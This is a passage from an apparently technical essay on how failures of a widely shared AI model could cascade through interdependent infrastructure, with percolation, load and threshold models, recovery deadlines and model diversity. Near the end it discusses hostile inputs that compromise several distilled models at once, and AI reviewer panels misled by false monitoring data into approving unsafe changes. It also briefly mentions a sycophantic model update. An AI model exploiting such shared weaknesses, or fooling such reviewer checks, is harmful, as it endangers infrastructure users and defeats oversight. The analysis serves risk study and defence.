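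The table overstates the danger for most real systems, because their networks depend on one another only in part. It can also understate the danger, because it assumes that a site's nodes depend only on one another. Suppose instead that a power node depends on a router in another town, which depends on a pump elsewhere, which depends on a different power node. If the networks depend on one another in a loop like this, with the links between nodes placed at random, Gao and colleagues calculate that about ln N failures bring down nearly all N nodes in each network before any network breaks apart. With 10,000 nodes in each network, about nine failures are enough.

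Redundancy changes the collapse point more than the placement of failures does. In *Redundant interdependencies boost the robustness of multiplex networks*, Radicchi and Bianconi (2016) let a node work if its counterpart in at least one other network works. With three networks and k = 4, their equation predicts collapse when 37.6% of nodes fail independently, compared with 8.2% without redundancy. Adapting the equation to sites that fail in all three networks together raises the threshold to 54.6%. Even with this redundancy, shared failures do less damage to the networks as a whole than independent ones, because a node that survives alone at its site still can't work. They do more damage only when one working unit per site is enough.

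### What published models assume

Published cascade models cover both shared and independent failures, though a reader may not notice which one applies to a given model. Many use a multiplex network, in which the same nodes appear in several layers and each layer has its own kind of link. A node's copies in different layers are called replicas.

In multiplex models, initial damage usually hits all of a node's replicas together. Cellai and colleagues give each node a single variable that records whether it was damaged in every layer. Coghi and colleagues do the same for airports that two airlines share, which is reasonable because snow closes an airport to both. *Percolation in real multiplex networks* (2016) also uses one variable per node for all layers. In these models, p is the share of sites that survive. Applied to AI failures, this assumes that one AI model always runs every node at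 the sites it has reached.

Boccaletti and colleagues use both assumptions in the same review. In their section on multiplex networks, damage strikes a node together with all its replicas, which they say is necessary if the replicas stand for a single node. In their section on networks of networks, each layer loses nodes independently, and p^M replaces p. Radicchi and Bianconi damage replicas independently and state how this differs from the usual assumption. They note that with two layers, their equations match the usual ones once p² replaces p.

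The same pair of random networks with k = 4 can therefore have a published threshold of 0.614 or 0.783, depending on whether p refers to sites or to the nodes of each network. *Weak percolation on multiplex networks* (2013) says that multiplex networks and networks with one-to-one dependence are equivalent for percolation. This holds for the cascade only if both start from the same surviving pairs. For an AI model that runs in several infrastructures, the choice of p isn't a matter of convention, because a_AB depends on where the instances are. It can lie anywhere between its values under the two assumptions, or even below its value in the independent case.

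### An AI layer that everything depends on

The limiting case is a shared AI service that every node in every infrastructure needs to work. Network scientists would draw it as a star, with the AI layer in the centre. If all of its instances fail, p is zero and every node stops in the first step, whatever the mean degree or the number of networks, so the cascade calculation adds nothing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that correlation alone doesn't demonstrate a cascade, though an outside observer who saw electricity, telephones and water stop together might call it one.

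The cascade matters again when some nodes can do without the AI layer. Let q_i be the share of infrastructure i that can't, for example because it has no manual control to fall back on. A fault with activation fraction φ leaves that infrastructure with a surviving share of

1 − φq_i.

Two earlier papers, *Robustness of Network of Networks with Interdependent and Interconnected links* (2013) and *Localized attack on clustering networks* (2016), model star-shaped systems with the same kind of partial dependence on a central network. An infrastructure that depends only on the AI layer behaves as a single network. With k = 4, it keeps a giant component as long as φq_i is below 75%. When φ is 1 and q_i is 60%, about 26% of its nodes still work.

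Infrastructures that also depend on each other are much more fragile. The table shows two fully interdependent networks with k = 4 after all the instances fail, assuming the nodes that need the AI layer are scattered independently in each network.

| Share of each network that needs the AI layer | Pairs lost in the first step | Nodes not working at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 36% | 56.5% |
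| 22% | 39% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cascade does most of the damage just past the collapse threshold, at a share of 22%. As the share grows, the first step destroys more and leaves less for the cascade. (About 4% of the nodes don't work even without a fault.)

A partial fault in a layer that every node needs can have the same effect as a complete fault in a layer that only some nodes need. When every node needs the AI layer and partners share an instance, a failure of 30% of the instances stops 30% of the pairs, and 55.8% of the nodes survive the cascade. If each node has its own instance and partners fail independently, the same failure rate stops 51% of the pairs and no nodes survive.

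The same applies when the infrastructures depend on the AI layer to different degrees. For example, three interdependent infrastructures with k = 4 might have 20%, 10% and 5% of their nodes unable to work without the AI layer. If the dependent nodes are at the same sites, with the smaller groups inside the largest, a complete failure of the layer leaves p = 0.8 and 60.5% of the nodes working. If they are scattered independently, p is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.684, and all three infrastructures collapse. Manual controls at the sites where only the second or third infrastructure needs the AI layer would prevent the collapse, though the 20% of nodes in the first infrastructure would still stop.

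## Overload, thresholds and recovery

Percolation treats a failed node as permanently absent, so the node affects others only by no longer connecting or supporting them. This doesn't fit an AI instance that keeps running and sends wrong commands, a substation that shuts down because its neighbours have, or a system that engineers repair while it is failing.

### Instances that keep running

Suppose a faulty update makes all the AI instances that steer power through a grid send too much power at once. The instances keep running, so no node has failed, the initial damage is zero, and a percolation model predicts no cascade. But the extra power could overload equipment, including equipment that no AI controls.

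In *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005) designed the CASCADE model to capture the main features of large blackouts while staying simple enough to solve exactly. It has n identical components, each with a random load drawn uniformly between a minimum and a maximum.

1. A disturbance adds the same load to every component.
2. Every component whose load is now above its limit fails.
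3. Each failure adds a fixed load to every other component.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a round causes no failures.

It helps to measure load as a fraction of the range between the lightest and the heaviest load. Let d be the amount by which the disturbance pushes the most heavily loaded component past its limit, and w the load that each failure adds to the others. Because the loads are evenly spread, d is also the share of components that fail at once, on average. Each failure then directly causes about nw more. If d + nw is at most 1, the probability that exactly s components fail in total is

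(n choose s) · d · (d + sw)^(s−1) · (1 − d − sw)^(n−s).

In a large system the process is close to a branching process, in which every failure independently causes further failures. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, use this to derive an average total of

nd/(1 − nw).

With n = 1,000 and d = 0.02, the disturbance brings down 20 components at first. If each failure causes 0.5 others, the total is 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40. If each causes 0.9 others, the total is 200. The exact distribution gives 40 and 185. The second figure is lower than the approximate 200 because unusually large cascades start to run out of components.

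The table compares the disturbance with other ways of starting a cascade in the same system, using exact averages.

| Start of the cascade | Total failures if each causes 0.5 others | Total failures if each causes 0.9 others |
|---|---|---|
| One component fails | 2 | 9 |
| Twenty random components fail at the same moment | 39 | 161 |
| A disturbance adds 2% to every load | 40 | 185 |

The disturbance does about 15% more damage than twenty simultaneous random failures when each failure causes an average of 0.9 others. Both start with about the same number of failed components, but the disturbance also leaves every surviving component closer to its limit.

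Twenty separate failures, each repaired before the next, also bring down 185 components in total on average. But fewer than 2% of cascades that start with one failure reach 100 components, compared with about three-quarters of those that start with the disturbance. An operator who can cope with nine failures at a time may not be able to cope with 185.

#### Why acting together matters

The number d already accounts for the safety margin, which is the gap between the most heavily loaded component's normal load and its limit. A disturbance smaller than this margin causes no failures.

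Suppose 400 AI instances steer the load on the 1,000 components, and their wrong commands together add 5% to every load. If the margin is 3%, d is 2%, as in the table. If each instance contributes equally, 240 can go wrong at once without causing any failures. If each failure causes 0.9 others, about 93 components fail on average when 320 instances go wrong, and about 185 when all 400 do.

The activation fraction φ therefore has a threshold here too, but for a different reason than in percolation. If the 400 instances erred independently 10% of the time, about 40 would be wrong at any moment, with a standard deviation of 6, so they would almost never use up the margin. A shared fault that makes all 400 wrong uses it up every time. In this model, common-mode errors make a cascade much more likely, and somewhat larger than the same number of random component failures would.

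The effect is even stronger in a heavily loaded system, where each failure causes more than one other on average. If each causes 1.1, the branching approximation gives a single failure an 18% chance of bringing down every component, and 20 initial failures a 97% chance. Dobson and colleagues consider a more extreme case, where each failure causes two others and the disturbance causes only two initial failures on average. In 80% of cases all 1,000 components fail, and in 14% none do. If a cascade grows beyond a certain size, it always reaches every component.

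Dobson and colleagues recommend designing and operating systems so that nw stays below 1 by some margin, though they admit that this costs money because it limits how much power the grid can carry. The margin also helps less against a shared fault than against single failures. At nw = 0.9, a single failure stops after nine components on average, but the shared disturbance brings down 185.

They also speculate that controlling a power system over an internet, or through certain global control schemes, could make cascades more likely by adding many individually unlikely interactions. They note that traditional power controls often deliberately reduce interactions by separating devices by distance, frequency and time scale. A single AI model that controls many devices could remove some of that separation. It could then raise w as well as d, for example if all its instances responded to a failure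 by shifting power onto the same lines.

#### When failures load only some components

CASCADE has no map, because every failure adds load to every other component. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *Probabilistic Load-Dependent Cascading Failure with Limited Component Interactions*, generalise it so that each failure loads only a random sample of the others. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Threshold for the Outbreak of Cascading Failures in Degree-degree Uncorrelated Networks*, go further and load only the neighbours of a failed node. In their model a node can carry a fraction α more than its normal load, and a failed node adds a fixed load Δ to each neighbour that is still working. A large cascade can start from a few random failures if

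(k − 1)Δ/α ≥ 1.

With k = 8 and Δ = 0.01, this happens when spare capacity is 7% or less.

Now suppose that spare capacity is 10%, so the network can withstand a few random failures. Suppose also that wrong commands add 0.01 to the load of every node, as much as one failed neighbour would add. Normal loads in this model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A node with a load of L has a margin of 0.1L, so every node with a load below 0.1 fails immediately. These nodes make up 10% of the network, and their failures then add load to their neighbours.

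### Nodes that fail when enough neighbours have

In a percolation model, a node keeps working as long as it has one link to the giant component, but some equipment needs more. A substation, for example, may shut down if too many of the lines or stations around it are out, even if it is still connected.

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gives each node a threshold θ, and the node fails permanently once at least that fraction of its neighbours has failed. Watts introduced the model to explain events as different as fashions and power failures. Most later work on it concerns the spread of opinions, so its results for infrastructure mainly show what could happen.

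If a cascade starts from a single node, it can grow only through nodes that fail after losing one neighbour. These vulnerable nodes have at most 1/θ links. Watts shows that a global cascade, meaning one that reaches a fixed share of even an infinitely large network, is possible if

Σ m(m − 1)D_m > k,

where D_m is again the share of nodes with m links and the sum now covers only vulnerable nodes. With θ = 0.18, nodes with up to five links are vulnerable, and in a random network the condition holds for k between about 1 and 5.8. Networks with fewer links are too fragmented for a cascade to spread, and in networks with more links most nodes have enough working neighbours to withstand the loss of one.

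Near the upper limit, global cascades are rare but very large. In 1,000 simulated trials with 1,000 nodes and k = 6.14, each starting from a single failed node, only one led to a global cascade, and the network would have looked stable until then.

#### How the size of the first group changes the outcome

A shared fault disables many nodes at once, so a node can lose several neighbours in the first step. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, solved Watts's model for an initial group of any size. Let v be the chance that a neighbour of a working node has failed by the end. Then

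v = (1 − p) + p Σ (mD_m/k) T_m(v),

where T_m(v) is the chance that at least θm of a neighbour's m − 1 other neighbours have failed. The first term covers neighbours that failed at the start, and the second covers those that the cascade brought down.

At θ = 0.18 and k = 8, a single failure dies out in a large network. But according to the equation, an initial failure of 0.64% of the nodes, or 64 in a network of 10,000, is enough to start a global cascade.

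Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, found similarly sharp limits in simulations. In a network of 4,500 nodes with k = 11.5, where a node failed after losing a quarter of its neighbours, about 215 initial failures (4.8% of the nodes) caused a total cascade about one time in five. Somewhat smaller groups never did, and somewhat larger ones always did. The range of sizes between never and always was typically no wider than about 10% of the group's size. Whitney's limits agree with those that Gleeson and Cahalane calculated.

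The equation also applies to a single random network with k = 4. In percolation theory, such a network can lose up to 75% of its nodes at random before its giant component vanishes.

| A node fails once this share of its neighbours is down | Initial damage that sets off a global cascade |
|---|---|
| One third | 3.4% |
| One half | 19.8% |
| Two thirds | None; the damage grows smoothly |

In the middle row, raising the initial damage from 19% to 20% of the nodes raises the final damage from 42% to 98%. The failure of an AI model that runs a fifth of the nodes can therefore bring down almost all of a network, even one that doesn't depend on any other network.

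A tipping point doesn't always exist. *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators* (Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2013) reports that for any threshold below 1 there is a critical size of the initial group. But *Influence of initiators on the tipping point in the extended Watts model* (Hasegawa and Nishioka, 2024) found no sudden jump for k = 6 and θ = 0.75. By the time enough nodes have failed for the cascade to spread, so many are gone that the rest no longer form a large connected network. The bottom row of the table shows the same effect.

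#### Shared and independent damage

In Watts's model, as in percolation, if the copies of an AI model are at randomly chosen nodes, their failure causes exactly as large a cascade as the random failure of the same number of nodes.

The shared fault changes the odds of reaching the tipping point, much as it does in interdependent networks. If 10,000 nodes each have an independent 4% chance of failing, the initial damage practically never reaches the 19.8% in the middle row. If one model runs 20% of the nodes and has a 10% chance of a fault in all its instances, the damage reaches that level in one period out of ten, though it averages only 2%.

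If nodes fail after losing a third of their neighbours, 4% independent damage is above the tipping point, so the network collapses every time. A shared cause would then make collapse rarer, as in the sparse interdependent networks.

Here too, cascades that start close to the tipping point are the slowest. Whitney observed "near death" behaviour around this point, in which the number of new failures per step falls almost to zero and then sometimes grows again until nearly the whole network has failed. When the initial group of failures is larger, this number falls less and rises sooner, so a cascade started by a fault in a widely used AI model can skip the slow phase.

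The position of the instances matters here as well. In a network of 5,000 nodes with k = 10, Singh and colleagues found that a global cascade needed fewer initial nodes when they were the best-connected ones than when they were chosen at random, whatever the threshold. Cascades from the best-connected nodes also finished sooner.

Clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, also helped cascades spread. Singh and colleagues tested this on a friendship network of 921 high-school students and on versions of it with the links shuffled. When 1% of the nodes failed at the start, cascades were larger and more likely in the original network than in the shuffled versions. In some runs, the cascade spread through one of the original network's two communities before it reached the other.

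#### When a bad neighbour is worse than a missing one

Watts's model gives every failed neighbour the same weight, but an AI instance that keeps running and sends wrong data to its neighbours could do more harm than one that has stopped. Nishioka and Hasegawa (2021), in *Cascading Behavior of an Extended Watts Model on Networks*, studied a version that fits this case, although they had influential people in mind. In their model, nodes directly linked to the initial group have their own threshold. With the threshold of other nodes fixed at 0.16, lowering that of the direct neighbours from 0.18 to 0.14 allowed global cascades in better-connected networks, and the effect grew as the initial group increased from 0.1% to 1% of the nodes.

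Hasegawa and Nishioka later found that such a network can have two tipping points. In their example with k = 10, the nodes next to the initial group form their own giant component once the group exceeds about 1.1% of the network. The remaining nodes have a giant component until the group reaches about 20.7%. Between these sizes, a cascade can sweep through the neighbours of the initial group and stop there. A somewhat larger initial group causes a second jump, in which the cascade also reaches the remaining nodes.

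A fault that does limited damage in a small AI model family would spread much further if the family later grew past the second tipping point. An operator who has seen only the limited damage might therefore overestimate the network's ability to stop such faults from spreading.

### Nodes that recover

Operators may be able to fix a shared fault with a single repair. For example, reverting a model to its previous version can restore thousands of instances at once, whereas a burnt-out server needs a technician.

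Most studies of recovery consider failures and repairs that happen at random times, independently for each node. In *Failure-recovery model with competition between failures in complex networks*, a 2016 paper, nodes fail for internal reasons or because a fraction of their neighbours is down, and they recover after a while. Depending on the rates, the system can oscillate or show hysteresis, which means its present state depends on its history as well as on current conditions.

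A simple version of such a model shows where the hysteresis comes from. Let x be the share of nodes that are down, and measure time in average repair times. A working node fails on its own at rate f, and because of its neighbours at rate cx², since x² is the chance that two given neighbours are both down. Then x changes at the rate

f(1 − x) + cx²(1 − x) − x.

This equation has the same boundaries between one and two stable states that *Impact of embedding on predictability of failure-recovery dynamics in networks* (2016) gives for its model. It can have two stable states only if c is greater than 27/8 and f is less than 1/8.

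With f = 0.04 and c = 5, the two stable states have 5% and 73% of the nodes down. If the system starts with fewer than 22% down, it settles at 5%, and if it starts with more, it settles at 73%. Repairs continue at the same pace in both states, but in the 73% state repaired nodes soon fail again because so many of their neighbours are down.

At these rates, independent failures keep the share of failed nodes in a network of 10,000 close to 5%, so it would take an extraordinary coincidence for them to push the network into the bad state. A shared fault can push it past the threshold in one step. If the fault disables 20% of the nodes while 5% of the others are down, 24% are down in total. The shared fault makes the bad state far more likely, but no worse. Because the network doesn't recover by itself, it stays in the bad state after the fault ends.

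#### How long an operator has to revert the model

A shared repair is faster than separate ones. In the example, if twenty per cent of the nodes failed from separate hardware faults and engineers repaired them at the usual pace, the system would end up in the bad state. If one AI model caused the same failures, reverting it in time would bring all its nodes back together, and the rest could recover.

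How much time the operator has depends on the model share. Suppose that instances stay down until someone reverts the model, that 5% of the other nodes are down when the fault strikes, and that all instances work again afterwards. The equation then gives these deadlines:

| Model share | Latest time to revert, in average repair times |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.35 |

If an ordinary repair takes ten hours, the operator has about 17 hours to revert a model that runs 10% of the nodes, but only three and a half if it runs 40%. After that, so many other nodes have failed that the system moves to the bad state even though the model works again. These figures depend on the rates f and c, which nobody has measured for infrastructure that AI controls, but for any rates that allow two stable states, the deadline gets shorter as the model's share of the nodes grows.

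The five days that OpenAI needed to reverse the sycophantic GPT-4o update would miss all three deadlines if repairs took ten hours.

#### Restarting after a collapse

Reverting the model may not restore the system once the cascade has finished. In *Persistent Threshold Dynamics with Recovery in Complex Networks* (2019), a node fails again immediately after its repair if more than half of its neighbours are still down. The paper calls this an unsustainable recovery.

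Gleeson and Cahalane's equation gives the number of nodes that must restart together. If some nodes restart while the others stay down, the network is in the same state as an intact one where the others have just failed. In the k = 4 network where nodes fail after losing half their neighbours, the restart holds only if fewer than 19.8% of the nodes stay down, so after a total collapse operators have to restart more than 80.2% at the same moment.

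Restarting only the AI instances that caused the collapse isn't enough to restore the network. If they run a random 20% of the nodes, fewer than 1% of all nodes stay up after the restart, mainly ones with no links to others. This is despite the network being able to withstand the loss of almost a fifth of its nodes before it collapses. Restarting neighbouring nodes would work better than restarting scattered ones, because neighbours support one another. This gives operators a reason to restore a system region by region, which the model's supplier can't do by reverting every instance in the country at once.

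A simultaneous restart can also cause an overload. Machines often draw extra power when they start, and thousands of AI instances that resume work together may all refill the same reservoirs or recharge the same batteries. In the CASCADE model, this surge acts as a new disturbance. In the example above, the margin is 3% and each failure causes 0.9 others on average. If restarting all the instances at once adds 5% to every load, about 185 components fail, as they did from the wrong commands. If the operator restarts the instances in two equal batches, and the first surge passes before the second begins, each surge adds 2.5%, which is less than the margin, and nothing fails.

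Without a margin, splitting the restart into batches would not reduce the average number of failures. That average is proportional to the disturbance size d, so two disturbances of half the size would together cause as many failures on average as one of full size. Splitting the restart would still let the operator stop after the first batch.

Nodes that depend on their neighbours therefore have to restart together, which conflicts with the need to restart nodes in turn when they share a limited supply. A system with both problems needs to restart in batches that are large and compact enough to support themselves but whose surge stays within the margin.

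The timing of independent repairs also matters. Most models assume that a failed node's chance of being repaired stays constant, but *Non-Markovian recovery makes complex networks more resilient against large-scale failures* (2019) studies repairs whose chance of completion depends on how long the node has been down. Reverting a shared model is an extreme departure from the constant-chance assumption, because no instance recovers until the operator acts, and then all of them do.

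## How far a mix of models reduces the risk

Operators can limit the initial damage by spreading their nodes over several model families, because a fault in one family leaves the others running. The benefit depends on where each family's instances are and on whether the families fail separately.

### Router software as a precedent

A few companies write the software for most of the internet's routers. In *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure* (2008), Caballero, Kampouris and colleagues studied what happens to a network when every router running the same software stops at once, for example after a defective upgrade. They took maps of real networks, removed the routers running each kind of software in turn, and measured the share of all routers that remained in the largest connected piece.

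One of the networks belonged to a large internet provider with a few hundred routers. It used eight implementations, but two of them ran on over 90% of the routers. When one implementation failed, 71.3% of the routers stayed connected on average, but only 5.5% did in the worst case. The average was much higher than the worst case because it gave equal weight to every implementation, including those that hardly any router used.

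Caballero and colleagues raised the provider's worst case to 76% by redistributing the same eight implementations among its routers. They limited the backbone routers, which connect the rest of the network, to the two implementations already in use there. Without that restriction, the worst case was 86.7%. The maximum is 87.5%, which is what remains when one of eight equal groups fails and no other router loses its connection.

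Five implementations were enough to keep at least half of the routers connected in the worst case and at least three-quarters on average. The backbone used two of them, and the access routers, which connect customers, used the other three.

The best placement method divided the network into contiguous regions of similar size and gave each region one implementation. Random placement did worse on average for any number of implementations below fourteen. When an implementation fails, the network loses the routers that run it and any router that could reach the rest only through them. Routers depend mostly on nearby routers, so failures within one region cut off few others, while scattered failures can cut off routers throughout the network. Even within one region, though, two backbone routers that back each other up should run different implementations, like a main controller and its standby.

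The region rule comes from single networks, and it can be dangerous when two networks depend on each other. If one model family runs a whole district, its failure could create a hole above the critical size that Berezin and colleagues found. Caballero and colleagues also measured only connections, so their results leave out the extra traffic the surviving routers would have to carry.

### Networks that withstand the loss of any one family

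Krause, Danziger and Zlatić (2015) developed a general theory of this problem, called colour-avoiding percolation, in *Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks*. Every node has a colour that stands for the weakness it shares with others, such as its model family. Two nodes are colour-avoiding connected if, for each colour, there is a path between them with no node of that colour, not counting the two end nodes. If the end nodes counted, no pair would qualify, because every node stops when its own family fails.

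Suppose C families of equal size run the nodes of a random network, each at randomly scattered nodes. The failure of one family removes 1/C of the nodes, and a surviving node keeps an average of k(C − 1)/C links. A giant component needs more than one link per node, so the network withstands the loss of any one family if

k > C/(C − 1).

A mix of two model families needs more than 2 links per node, a mix of three needs more than 1.5, and a mix of ten needs more than 1.11. Two families are therefore enough for a single network with 4 links per node (k = 4).

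The equations also give the share of nodes that can reach one another whichever family fails. For k = 4, this share is 63.5% with two families and 78.8% with three. It never exceeds 90.3%, even if every node has its own family, because a node with only one useful link depends on the neighbour at the other end. Krause and colleagues find that ten families, which they call colours, come close to this limit.

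Model families are rarely the same size in practice. *Color-avoiding percolation* (Krause, Danziger and Zlatić, 2016) shows that the threshold depends only on the largest family. For a random network with an average of k links per node, that threshold is a share of 1 − 1/k. With k = 4, a single network can survive losing any family that runs less than three-quarters of the nodes, however many small families run the rest. Moving nodes from the largest family to a smaller one therefore helps more than adding another small family, though the gain levels off once the two are nearly equal.

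### How many families two interdependent networks need

Two networks that depend on each other have a much higher threshold. If the same family always runs both nodes of a pair, the loss of one family leaves a surviving share of 1 − 1/C. If each network chooses its families independently, the share is (1 − 1/C)². Combining these shares with the threshold of Buldyrev and colleagues gives the minimum mean degree:

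- k > 2.4554 × C/(C − 1) if both partners run the same family;
- k > 2.4554 × (C/(C − 1))² if the networks choose independently.

The table shows the share of nodes still working for k = 4 after one of C equal families fails completely.

| Number of families | Both partners run the same family | Independent placement | Partners never run the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 49.6% | 0 | 0 |
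| 4 | 63.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 70.9% | 43.5% | 0 |
| 6 | 75.4% | 54.8% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 72.2% | 70.9% |

Three model families are enough if partners match their placements, but partners who place models independently need five. So two operators who each buy from a different mix of suppliers without comparing lists can be less protected than two who coordinate on fewer suppliers.

These minimums leave only a small margin for other failures. With five independently placed families, 64% of the pairs survive the loss of one family, and the threshold is 61.4%. If 4.1% of the pairs were already out of service, losing one family would bring down both networks. With three matched families, that margin is 7.9%. Sparser networks need many more families. At k = 3, which is typical of the power grids that Berezin and colleagues mention, the minimum is six matched families or eleven independent ones.

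An unequal mix reduces the risk less than an equal one. The internet provider in the router study had eight implementations, but at least one of them must have run on more than 45% of the routers. If an AI model had that share of the pairs in two interdependent networks with k = 4, a fault in all its instances would destroy both networks, no matter which models ran the rest. Two matched families are enough to prevent this if a fault never disables more than 77% of a family's instances.

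### More families, more faults

Each additional family is also one more thing that can fail. Suppose each family is equally likely to fail completely during a period too short for repairs, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that both networks collapse, again with k = 4 and equal families.

| Number of families | Matched partners, 1% fault chance | Matched partners, 10% fault chance | Independent placement, 1% fault chance | Independent placement, 10% fault chance |
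|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 19% | 2.0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 5.2% | 3.9% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 8.1% | 0.10% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 0.002% | 1.6% | 0.15% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 1.3% | 0.01% | 7.0% |

A small mix of models can be worse than a single model. With two families, a fault in either one is enough to cause collapse, so the chance of collapse nearly doubles. Under independent placement, one fault is also enough with three or four families. With five, the system can survive the loss of any one family, and the chance of collapse is a tenth of that for a single model if faults are rare. If each family has a 10% chance of a fault, the chance of collapse falls only from 10% to about 8%, because two faults in the same period are common. Above a fault chance of about 13%, five independently placed families are more likely to cause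 a collapse than one.

The table also shows that the risk of collapse does not fall steadily as families are added. With matched partners, collapse is more likely with four or five families than with three, because the system still tolerates only one failed family and there are more that could fail. With six families, the system tolerates two failures.

A mix of models that avoids collapse leaves fewer nodes working on average. With five independently placed families and a 10% fault chance, at least one family fails in 41% of periods, and the failure of a single family leaves 43.5% of the nodes working. On average, 71% of the nodes work, compared with 86% for a single model that fails completely one time in ten. An operator would therefore choose the mix only if avoiding total loss mattered more than keeping a high average.

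The calculation assumes that all the models are equally reliable. If the best model has a 1% chance of a fault and the operator adds four others with a 5% chance each, the chance of collapse rises from 1% to 1.6%. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues simulated attacks on computer networks and similarly found that diversity did not always improve security, because the result depended heavily on how vulnerable the alternative programs were. They also found that assuming vulnerabilities are independent overstates the effort an attacker needs.

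### Do different models fail separately?

The assumption of independence is most plausible for bad updates, because a supplier's update normally reaches only its own models and two suppliers have no reason to make the same mistake on the same day. But suppliers can share components. Caballero and colleagues point to flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used security library, that affected many otherwise different products. Independence is harder to defend for latent flaws and hostile inputs, because different models face the same difficulty.

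John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the classic test of this assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from one specification. The researchers ran each version on a million random test cases. Individual programs rarely failed, and six never did. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if failures were independent. That is still only about one case in 800, so a mix of programs did offer some protection, but much less than the assumption of independence predicts. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) attributes the coincident errors in such studies to shared specifications and difficult inputs.

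AI models show the same pattern. In Chen's test of 67 models, every model failed the same 17 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than the pairwise correlations predicted. The underestimate grows with the number of models, from none for pairs to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. In a pool of 15 models, a gap remained when Chen kept only one model from each provider.

A simple formula explains the growth. If a share h of the inputs defeats every model, and each model fails independently on the rest with probability e, then all m models fail with probability

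h + (1 − h)e^m.

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The first is a minimum that no number of families can lower.

Chen's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of shared faults. The best single model got 54 problems (16.4%) wrong, and every other model also failed on 17 of these, or about 31%. Suppose, as in the beta-factor model, that 30% of each family's faults hit all families at once. With five independently placed families and a 1% fault chance, the chance of collapse is then 0.35%, compared with 0.10% if no faults are shared. Five families therefore reduce the risk to about a third rather than a tenth. If only 10% of faults are shared, the chance of collapse is 0.18%.

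This uses a number from competition mathematics, and infrastructure faults could overlap more or less. In Chen's other tests, the overlap varied by task. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models failed on five (7.9%). On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all models failed on ten (12.7%). When many models choose from a few options, at least one tends to get the right answer by luck. Controllers that pick from a short list of switch settings may therefore all fail together less often than controllers that have to write their own plan. Even then, a model family that guesses correctly keeps only its own share of the nodes running, which may not be enough to prevent a collapse.

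#### Does another provider help?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that buying from more companies does not address the main source of correlation between models. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and separated each decision into a response to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models, and a pair's average capability explained roughly half of the variation in correlation across the 21 pairs. Whether the two models came from the same provider made no significant difference.

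Averaging does not remove the correlated part, so in this experiment the variance of the average remainder could not fall below about half that of a single model, however many models were averaged. The formula has the same form as the one for correlated node failures.

The conclusion is weaker for infrastructure because trading decisions differ from failures. It also rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent, and a test this small can easily miss a moderate provider effect. Other evidence shows a modest provider effect. In Chen's pool of 15 models, errors on a mix of subjects had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also reports that the correlation rises with both accuracy and a shared provider. *Correlated Errors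 in Large Language Models*, which compared the two Llama models, covered more than 350 models. Ross and colleagues summarise it as finding that models agreed on about 60% of their wrong answers.

A second provider still protects against a bad update or an outage at the first, although Ross and colleagues did not test this. It protects less against situations that good models tend to misjudge in the same way. If operators all insist on the most capable models, those models may also be the most similar to each other.

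#### Training on the same teacher

Models can also become more alike after they are built. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether students of the same teacher come to share weaknesses. It estimates how many distinct hostile inputs it takes to compromise every model in a pool. A low number means the models share weaknesses, so one attack works on several of them.

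They trained two pools first on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of inputs needed.

| Pool | Before | After the first teacher | After both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

After both rounds of training, an average of fewer than two inputs was enough for the six models. These estimates are upper limits because a better search might find inputs that work on more models at once.

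Testing each model separately would have missed much of this change. In a third pool of ten small models, the measure of shared weakness worsened by 15.0%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. Experiments with simple image classifiers showed the opposite. Pools whose models differed in design and training data needed more distinct inputs than pools whose models differed only in their random starting points.

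An inventory of model families should therefore record which models learned from the same teacher. Treating these models as independent would be too optimistic, but counting them as a single family would be too pessimistic, because the eight-model pool still kept more than two-thirds of its original resistance.

### When different models read the same false data

Even perfectly independent models can fail together if they all rely on the same source. He and Yu simulated groups of three reviewers who vote on risky changes to a computer system, such as deleting a copy of a database. If the monitoring data wrongly show that nobody is using the copy, a careful reviewer will approve the deletion. The simulation used no real AI models, so the researchers set the probability that a false source misleads each reviewer who sees it. The table shows how often the group approved an unsafe change when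 one source was false.

| Reviewers | Source of evidence | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three different models | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three different models | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

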